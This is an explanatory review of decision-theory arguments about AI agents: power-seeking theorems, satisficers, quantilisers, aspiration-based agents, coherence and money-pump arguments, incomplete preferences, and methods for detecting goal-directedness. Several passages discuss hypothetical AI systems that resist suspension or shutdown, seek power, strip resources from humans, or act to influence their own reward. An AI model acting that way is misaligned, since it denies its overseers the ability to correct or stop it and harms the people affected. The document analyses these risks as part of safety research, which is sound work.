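We also learn little about a particular agent from the fact that most rearrangements of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100 and murdering her at −500. Most ways of shuffling these numbers would make them a criminal, but their values came from their upbringing, not from shuffling. Engineers don't pick reward functions by shuffling either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

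A different model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2015, starts with an agent's priorities instead of counting reward functions. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model's universe consists of regions full of bits, and the agent gives each region a weight. The agent can ruin a good bit in one region to get the energy to restore a spent bit in another. If the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3, each exchange loses 1 and gains 3, so the agent strips the human region even though it places some value on it.

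Thorstad replies that designers would choose the weights, so they could give the human region the highest one. The agent would then move resources towards humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that even this would probably not give people what they want, because the agent would fill the region with good bits and burn the rest. But their argument depends on the agent having very different values from people, which the model assumes without explaining how this would come about.

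Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would be so badly mistaken about morality. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, explaining that its aim would be to reduce suffering. This is some evidence that such models can recognise the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what a system would do, because GPT-4o was only answering a hypothetical question.

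These objections successfully challenge the theorems as evidence of catastrophe, but they matter less for the broom, because its reason to avoid suspension comes from its own utility function and doesn't depend on counting the alternatives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a middle position. It accepts that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but finds that in many situations the agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they give, so the idea predicts nothing in those cases. According to the paper, the idea is likely to be more useful for predicting agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

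### Will anyone build a strict maximiser?

The argument about the broom requires an agent that judges everything by a single utility function. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, does not expect intelligent systems to work like this, because there are too many possibilities for any computer to score. A chess game lasts about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves per turn, which gives roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. The real world offers far more possibilities than either.

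Heylighen connects this to the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of countless possible consequences are worth considering. Animals cope by using many separate mechanisms that each respond to a particular situation. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has worked out whether the berry is poisonous. These mechanisms often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this makes behaviour more robust, because competing concerns make extreme solutions less likely. Language models similarly learn from human writing which next steps are plausible, and these do not include making paperclips out of people.

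On this view, forcing a system to maximise one quantity would make it less intelligent. It would have to judge every possible step by its effect on that quantity, so it would face the frame problem again. Heylighen thinks broad instrumental goals would worsen this problem. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and software bugs, then work out how its countermeasures affected one another.

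Maximisers do not need an exhaustive search, which the large numbers rule out. Shannon's chess program looks only a few moves ahead, and the broom can work out that a second broom would help without listing every possible obstacle. Heylighen agrees that rules of thumb can shrink a search, but argues that they depend on the type of problem and that a general system needs many local judgements about what is relevant. This is a good reason to doubt that a general system would follow one fixed objective at every step, but it does not rule out a system that uses such judgements to search efficiently for ways to raise one quantity.

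Heylighen also makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour the ones that spread best, and they might compete with people for electricity. This danger would come from evolution and would not require anyone to write down a utility function.

### Satisficing

If maximisation causes the trouble, designers could build agents that aim for less than the maximum. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, one broom is enough, so it does not have to make a second.

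A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough, and that includes using a thousand brooms. It has no reason to seek or avoid extreme actions, so its behaviour depends on which acceptable action its search finds first. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, notes that a satisficer would still accept maximising. A satisficer can also perform worse than necessary, since it may choose an action that barely meets the threshold when a better one would take no more effort. If the threshold is hard to reach, the only acceptable actions may be extreme ones.

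### Quantilisers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantiliser. Her motivating example is a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to its original probability.

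This limits how much more likely any action can become. An action with an ordinary probability of p has a probability of p/q if it makes the cut, and 0 if it does not. Harm that the utility function leaves out can therefore rise only by the same factor:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

Suppose Mickey knows 1,000 equally likely ways an apprentice might fill the cauldron. One of them causes a flood, with a harm of 10, so the expected harm from an apprentice is 0.01. In the worst case, that method also scores highest on the broom's utility function.

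| q | Methods the broom chooses from | Worst-case chance of a flood | Worst-case expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

A maximiser would choose the flood every time. The bound holds even if Mickey does not know which method causes floods and leaves floods out of the utility function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is probably safe, but a search for the highest score might pick the rotten one.

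Quantilising limits performance, because a quantiliser will probably miss a brilliant plan that its ordinary distribution makes very unlikely. A smaller q improves the expected score but weakens the safety bound. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents q as a setting that users can adjust to suit their tolerance for risk. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q may seem to keep improving performance until the system suddenly fails.

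The bound is also only as reliable as the ordinary distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where designers would get a distribution they can trust, and notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that are quantilisers too. The bound weakens as plans get longer. If an agent picks from the best tenth of actions at each of three steps, a particular sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times more likely than usual. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but there may be far too many plans to rank.

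The power-seeking results also apply to quantilising, because Turner and Tadepalli extend them to several decision rules besides maximisation. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant calls training a quantiliser an open problem and prefers risk-averse agents, for which each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent might accept a small, certain payment instead of gambling on seizing a fortune. It would still maximise utility, though, and this kind of risk aversion would not stop the broom from trying to become more certain that its one cauldron is full.

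### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA's own designs give the agent a target instead of a threshold. In the simplest version, the agent acts so that the expected total of some quantity equals a chosen value, which the project calls an aspiration. A broom with an aspiration of 0.999 would not add a second broom, because that would bring the value to 0.9999 and miss the target.

SatisfIA proves that an agent with a correct world model can meet such a target if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. The easiest way to meet the target can be disastrous. An agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could get the expected temperature exactly right by tossing a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

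The project's algorithm is designed to avoid this by mixing less extreme actions. In the project's example, an agent with an aspiration of 4 apples can always reach the market on foot, but the market sells apples only in packs of three. The agent could walk there and buy two packs with probability 2/3, and otherwise stay at home. It could instead always walk there, then buy two packs with probability 1/3 and one pack with probability 2/3. Both plans average 4 apples, but with the second the agent never comes home without any.

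At each step, the algorithm picks one action expected to land at or below the target and another expected to land at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected result equal the target. It then adjusts the target based on what happened. For example, an agent with a target of 3 apples might take public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of getting it to the market. If it gets there, it will aim for 4.5 apples on average, because 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

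Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, will maximise a quantity, but many policies can hit a target in the middle of the range. SatisfIA researchers want to use this freedom to choose safer policies, such as those that change the environment less or behave less unusually. But designers then have to define and measure "less change", which is difficult for the reasons Yudkowsky gave.

These agents give up improvements even when accepting them would have no downside. If a broom with a target of 0.999 can only do nothing or use two brooms, it has to leave the cauldron empty about once in every 1,100 attempts to avoid succeeding too often. SatisfIA reduces this problem by letting the target be a range. The guarantee also depends on a correct world model, and it covers only the average, so individual results may be far from the target. The project requires programmers to write the decision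 procedure by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which rules out a single large neural network that learns to make decisions during training.

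## Does every system have a utility function?

SatisfIA's researchers want to build agents that do not maximise anything. In one sense this is impossible, because anyone who knows how an agent behaves can write down a utility function that the agent maximises perfectly. Daniel Dewey gave a method for doing this that works for every agent, including those that pursue no goal in the ordinary sense.

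### A utility function for a copying program

Take a program that prints whatever its user types. Following Dewey's recipe, define

u(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the program would take, and 0 otherwise

When the user types "cat", printing "cat" keeps the utility at 1, and printing anything else makes it 0. The program prints "cat", so it maximises u. A program that prints words backwards maximises a different function, which gives 1 for printing "tac". The recipe also covers programs that act at random, if we count the random numbers as observations.

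Dewey's u requires every action to match, and this matters. Suppose u instead added 1 for each matching action, and printing "quit" switched the computer off. If the user types "quit" at the third step, the program copies it and finishes with a total of 3. Printing something else would lose one point but keep the computer running, for a total of 9 after ten steps, so the copying program does not maximise that sum. Under Dewey's version, a single departure makes the utility 0 for good, so departing never increases it.

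We learn nothing new about the program from knowing u. If we have only seen it copy short words, we can't use u to predict what it will do with a word a million letters long, because u assigns 1 to whatever the program does, and we have to find that out before we can calculate u. If a fault cuts the output off after 4,096 letters, the shortened output gets a 1, as any other output would, so no behaviour could show that the program was failing to maximise u.

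An even simpler function gives 0 to every history. All actions then tie for the highest score, so any behaviour at all maximises it.

Ordinary utility functions are informative partly because they are much shorter than the behaviour they describe. For example, 1,000 outcomes form 499,500 pairs, but 1,000 numbers are enough to determine the choice in every pair, and every choice between gambles on those outcomes. Dewey's function contains the whole program, so it is no shorter than the program itself.

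### Describing a system and explaining how it works

The two courier robots that always took the same route had the same utility function, although only one calculated with it. The claim that a system can be described as maximising u is about what the system does, while the claim that it works by maximising u is about how it produces its behaviour. The copying program shows that the first claim can be true when the second is false.

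An engineer could turn Dewey's recipe into a machine. It would run the copying program to get an output, label that output 1 and every other output 0, and print the output with the highest label. This machine does take an argmax, and reversing the labels would change what it prints. But the copying program has already determined the output before the labelling begins, so the engineer could remove the labelling and the argmax and the machine would still print the same thing. The machine also never predicts what will happen after it prints a word, whereas the water-tank agent opens its valve because of a prediction about the tank. Using predictions lets the agent choose sensibly in situations its engineer never considered.

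### What a money pump shows

Dewey's recipe makes "has a utility function" true of everything. Coherence arguments are meant to show something more substantial, that an agent must act as if it had a utility function if it avoids certain self-defeating choices. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that agents without a consistent utility function can lose things they value and get nothing in return.

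In the talk published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If each preference is strong enough to justify a $20 taxi ride, someone who starts in Berkeley will ride to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, spending $60 to end up where they started. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. No utility function over cities fits these preferences, because Berkeley would need a higher utility than San Jose, San Jose a higher utility than San Francisco, and San Francisco a higher utility than Berkeley.

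An agent can lose out in this way even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator with a limited budget who spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down equipment that would save a life for every $100,000. The same money could have saved ten people. To avoid this waste, the administrator has to fund everything that costs less than some amount per life saved and nothing that costs more. Yudkowsky notes that many people in a psychology experiment were angry that an administrator would even consider such a trade-off.

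The third example is a version of Allais's choices with rounder numbers:

| | Option A | Option B | Most people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million | A |
| Game 2 | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million | B |

As in the earlier version, no utility function fits both popular choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the popular choice in game 1 requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million), and the popular choice in game 2 requires it to be smaller.

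Game 2 is the same as tossing a coin and playing game 1 only if it lands heads. Yudkowsky uses this to show how someone who makes both popular choices can lose two pennies. A switch, initially set to A, determines which option the player gets if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, the player faces game 2, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, the player faces game 1, prefers A, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player could have had the same $1 million by leaving the switch alone. If the coin lands tails, the player has paid one penny for nothing.

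A player who foresees the second payment can refuse to make the first, but then the switch stays at A even though the player prefers B. To get B, the player has to pay once and then leave the switch alone after the coin lands heads, although A looks better at that point.

Yudkowsky concludes that once designers have removed most behaviour of this kind from an advanced agent, the agent will act as if it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. For this reason, he discusses future AI in terms of utility functions instead of any particular learning algorithm.

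### Losses depend on what an agent values

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion has much less content than it seems to. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez reconstructs the argument from two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed. It follows that we can't infer that a system is goal-directed just because its behaviour maximises a utility function. Fernandez thinks this reasoning is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

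One of Shah's examples is a robot whose motors twitch according to a random number generator. Nobody can run a money pump on it, because it does not trade one thing for another. Dewey's recipe supplies a utility function for it, and if the robot breaks down, that function assigns 1 to a history in which it breaks down at that moment. The robot does not protect itself or collect spare parts. Shah agrees that nobody would build a powerful AI like this, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI, not a consequence of the mathematics.

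The travelling example has the same gap, because a tourist who enjoys riding in circles gets three pleasant rides for $60 and loses nothing of value. We can call this behaviour self-defeating only if we already know that the traveller cares about money and which city they end up in, and not about the rides. A utility function over whole histories can give a high value to going round in circles, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not rule out such a function.

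In a discussion below the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, Shah says that an argument for AI risk must separately explain why an AI would be goal-directed. Shah adds that plausible explanations exist, and does not conclude that advanced AI will be harmless.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote the essay, disputes an earlier step in the reasoning. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems these writers cite and found that none proves this claim.

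| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose overall | Any constraint on preferences |
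| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A defence of completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments might fill the gap by showing that an agent loses out if it breaks one of the axioms. Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having to choose an option doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways: it can be indifferent between the options, or it can neither prefer one nor be indifferent.

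Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot makes them prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may still not give them one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, yet the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

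A money pump can exploit preferential gaps. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, and can trade both for the album. They can then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but together the trades cost them a dollar.

But their preferences don't require them to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, someone who has given up the egg and the dollar would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than what they gave up.

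Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy rules out B and leaves C. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

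In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues for transitivity, independence and continuity, but these arguments all assume completeness, so Thornley's objection affects them too. The argument for continuity is also weaker than the others because it involves no certain loss. It shows only that an agent might pay a fixed amount, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some bad outcome.

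Shah responded to Thornley with a small theorem about an agent that has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other. If the agent would never pay a positive total for a series of moves that returns it to its starting world, its preferences cannot be circular. For example, if such an agent would pay to move from Berkeley to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to San Jose, it must demand money to move from San Jose back to Berkeley.

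Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah's theorem also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. By the end, the two agreed on what the theorems prove and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

### Would incomplete preferences last?

Thornley's objection has practical consequences. In the *Fantasia* example, the correction for the suspend button had to make two expected utilities exactly equal, and any difference gave the broom a reason to interfere. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make a system that people can shut down. A system with a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing would not start to resist or seek shutdown just because one option became slightly better.

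John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a system would tend to get rid of its own preferential gaps. They picture two people who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Cheese is the default topping that both like least, and sausage is the favourite of both. They disagree about the three in between:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
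| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when they could reach pepperoni by swapping to anchovy first.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree to drop these two vetoes. Suppose dropping them turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John loses 10 on the first set of swaps and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 and loses 10, so each is 10 better off. If there were thirty swaps from anchovy to pepperoni instead of ten, David would lose 30 and gain only 20. The pair can fix this with a random draw that binds David to the agreement with probability one third. Once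 both vetoes are gone, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which a utility function can represent.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they make the agreement but consider only the next swap when they trade. They also need the same beliefs about which offers will arrive.

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule rather than from incomplete preferences. An agent with the same preferences could accept anchovy in place of mushroom, then pepperoni in place of anchovy, and then refuse to go back to mushroom. It would reach pepperoni without ranking anchovy against the other two. If offered mushroom in exchange for anchovy, its choice would depend on whether it had turned down pepperoni earlier. No utility function over toppings alone can describe this behaviour, although one over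 histories can.

An agent can avoid a sure loss without completing its preferences. But designers might still give advanced AI systems complete preferences, or training might produce them, if such preferences take fewer resources or work better.

### Selection and training

Many defenders of coherence arguments rely on selection rather than proof. Levine suggests that agents who pay to trade in circles end up poorer, so competition may gradually favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. In a related reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence arguments may not guarantee that an AI will consistently act to make certain outcomes more likely, but thinks they still describe a pressure in that direction.

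Training can also limit which utility functions are plausible. If engineers score a courier robot on deliveries per hour, training will discourage it from driving in circles. A utility function that assigns high value to circular routes is still mathematically possible, but training is unlikely to produce a robot that fits it. Defenders therefore see the functions over histories in Shah's argument as a distraction, since an agent trained on its results will probably care about results.

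This argument is reasonable, and it gives Shah the extra premise that the theorems lack. The conclusion now depends on how people train AI systems. Training can only remove inconsistencies that affect the score in situations that come up, so the trained courier might still have circular preferences among options it never has to choose between.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives several reasons to expect the pressure to be weaker than it sounds. It cites research by others showing that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences do not fit expected utility, and that evolution can sustain such preferences. It also points to limits on computing power, which Levine too considers a serious problem for the standard model. An efficient system will keep an inconsistency if removing it takes more effort than it saves. For example, a robot that loses a penny a year to inconsistent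 choices has little reason to spend a pound checking them.

Another answer to Shah is to restrict what u may depend on. Suppose u takes only a snapshot of the world as input, with no record of the agent's actions. Dewey's function is then impossible to write, because it depends on whether each action matched the program's. The traveller's circular rides also count as a loss, since the snapshots before and after differ only by $60.

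Snapshots leave out things that designers may care about. A patient who agreed to an operation and one who was forced to have it could be in the same physical condition a year later. The designer can include a record of consent in the snapshot, but including a record of everything the agent has done allows Dewey's function again. The restriction also allows the function that gives 0 to everything. A useful restriction has to exclude both functions while still allowing goals that depend on the past in ordinary ways.

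### When objectives conflict

Even if designers can give a system a single utility function, they may have reasons not to. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* considers systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons, tools that assess the risk criminal defendants pose, and programs that allocate doctors' time. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator had a single aim, to save as many lives as possible, which implies a consistent price per life. A real hospital also has to weigh the length of lives against their quality, and the total benefit against how fairly it is shared.

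Eckersley draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that some sets of attractive moral principles contradict one another. One of them can be illustrated with four populations, where a welfare of 100 is very high and a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 means a life barely worth living:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at 100 |
| X | The same 1,000 people at 101, plus a million people at 1 |
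| Y | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| Z | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Each of the following comparisons rests on one of Arrhenius's principles:

- X is at least as good as W, because everyone in W gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
- Y is at least as good as X, because it is perfectly equal. (The principle requires this only when the number of badly off people is large enough. We assume that a million is.)
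- Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off.
- W is at least as good as Z, because there is some population of very happy people that is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. (We assume that W is one.)

Together, these comparisons imply that Z is better than itself. A utility function gives each population a single number, so it must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback does not solve this problem if the function still ranks every outcome.

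A designer could instead try to combine the conflicting objectives at a fixed rate of exchange, for example by adding total welfare to 1,000 times average welfare. For 1,000 people with an average welfare of 50, each term is 50,000, so the two objectives count equally. But if the population grows to a million with the same average, total welfare rises to 50 million while the other term stays at 50,000. Average welfare then contributes only about 0.1% of the score.

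Eckersley proposes letting the system treat some outcomes as incomparable, or assign probabilities to different rankings. At least two of the comparisons in a circle like this one have to be uncertain. If only the comparison between W and Z were uncertain, the other three would still imply that Z is better than W.

The system then needs a way to act when neither option is better. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for another option. Eckersley considers none of these ideal but expects some to be workable in particular applications. Thornley's policy would add some protection against money pumps.

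This is an argument about what designers ought to build. An engineer can still write a utility function that violates one of Arrhenius's principles, and some philosophers think we should give one of them up, for example by accepting that a large enough population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley replies that adopting such a view in a deployed system would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about it.

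### When the claim could be false

Without limits on what counts as a utility function, every system has one. Any action maximises a function that is zero everywhere, and a function written after the fact can give the highest value to whatever the system did. The claim that a system has a utility function can be false only if the person making it says in advance what the function may depend on, derives it from some of the system's choices, and uses it to predict others.

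To test the courier robot this way, its engineer first specifies that only three outcomes matter: on time, late and broken. The robot's choices between a late delivery and a gamble gave "late" a utility of 0.7, which implies that it should prefer route C to route A. If it takes route A instead, no utility function over these outcomes fits all of its choices. The engineer could account for this choice by adding "late on a Tuesday" as a fourth outcome, but that would be a new claim that needs its own test.

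*Utility Engineering* (2025) asks language models similar questions. It calls a model's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, and uses the model's preferences to calculate utilities for different outcomes. It also tests whether the model values each gamble at its expected utility.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting people's preferences for training AI, which always makes them pick one of two options and never lets them call the two incomparable. According to the paper, this can make a fully rational person look less than rational. A single forced choice between the egg and the album cannot reveal a preferential gap. To detect one, researchers would have to add a dollar to one option, ask again, and check whether the choices become consistent.

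Testing how a system works requires changing the consequences of its actions. A natural candidate for the copying program's utility function is one that gives 1 when the printed word matches the word the user typed. Suppose a technician crosses two wires in the printer, so that the command for "a" prints "b" and vice versa. A system that maximised this function, and whose world model included the fault, would send the command for "b" whenever the user typed "a". The copying program still sends the command for "a", so it does not maximise this function, although it does maximise the one from Dewey's recipe.

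## How can one tell whether a system is pursuing a quantity?

An engineer who can read a program's code can check whether a utility function selects its actions. A large neural network is much harder to read, so researchers usually have to infer what it pursues from its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this approach the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

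*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with three examples adapted from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

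By this standard, a system can have a goal without calculating any utilities. The courier robot that looks up its route in a table qualifies as much as the one that calculates utilities, as long as both keep choosing well.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's proposal into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an "agent" by a goal it pursues, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The calculation has three steps:

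1. List the possible devices and the possible agents, and give each a prior weight.
2. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is if the system is a device (D) and if it is an agent (A), averaging over each list.
3. Apply Bayes' rule, starting from even odds: P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

One experiment tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this world heads for one of the balloons, while a device reacts only to its own last move and the cell in front of it. These two inputs have 24 combinations, with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices.

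The device hypothesis predicts repetitive behaviour well. The first time the triangle meets a particular combination, the hypothesis gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle always makes the same move there, that move's probability rises to 2/5 on the second visit, 1/2 on the third and 4/7 on the fourth. The agent hypothesis predicts better when the triangle passes through many different situations on its way to one place.

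The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
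| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device, which gives a 99.9% probability that it is an agent. For the random moves, the probability that the triangle is a device is 92%, but this means little because neither hypothesis explains those moves well.

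The results also depend on which agents are on the list. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally. With fixed goals, the agent score is 92.1, and the triangle counts as a device. Keeping the list of goals short also stops the test from being trivial, since an unrestricted list would include a utility function that fits whatever the triangle did.

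A longer list of devices causes a different problem. If it includes every possible program, some will work out what an agent with a given goal would do and then do it. The device hypothesis can then never score worse than the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the extra code. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, so that describing an agent as a device is heavily penalised again.

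### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that we cannot identify agents only from what they actually do. They give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is optimal for stopping the water, although the rock is not trying to stop anything. Kenton and colleagues add that the test by Orseau and colleagues works poorly when a system makes a single choice between two options, because a description of that choice is already as short as it can be.

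Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

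0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both changes happen together, it should go right again.

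The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by making cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

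We can test the water tank systems in the same way. The gauge prints 0 when the tank is half empty. If an engineer connects its display to the valve, so that printing 1 would open the valve and fill the tank, the gauge still prints 0, which shows that it is not an agent. The tank agent passes a similar test. If the engineer reverses the valve's wiring and the agent's world model includes the change, the agent sends the command "shut" to open the valve. The float valve fails, as the example of the cracked pipe showed.

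The system must have a chance to learn about the change. A tank agent that has no information about the new wiring will send the wrong command, just as a simple device would. This makes a negative result hard to interpret, especially for a neural network, because the experimenter may not know whether the network failed to detect the change or was not pursuing the quantity.

The answer also depends on whether we include the process that created the system. A thermostat will not adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most reinforcement-learning systems the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the policy it produces usually does not. In their view, simple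 agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

By the same reasoning, even the gauge becomes part of an agent if we include the engineer who would repair it when it gave a wrong reading. But this agent's goal is to keep the reading accurate, not to keep the tank full.

The causal definition also helps with systems in which one part computes values and another acts on them. In a common design called actor-critic, the critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues show that the system as a whole has an incentive to influence the reward, even though the critic is trained only to estimate it accurately. Their algorithm identifies the actor as a second agent, and the incentive appears in a simpler diagram that combines the two. A diagram in which only the critic is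 an agent could wrongly suggest that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Both of these methods sort systems into two classes, although Orseau and colleagues attach a probability to the result. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular utility function. Their measure has three steps:

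1. Choose a candidate utility function u.
2. Predict how a system pursuing u would behave at each level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Take the prediction that best fits the system's actual decisions, and measure how much better it is than guessing.

For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Including every level of competence allows a clumsy system to still count as pursuing a goal.

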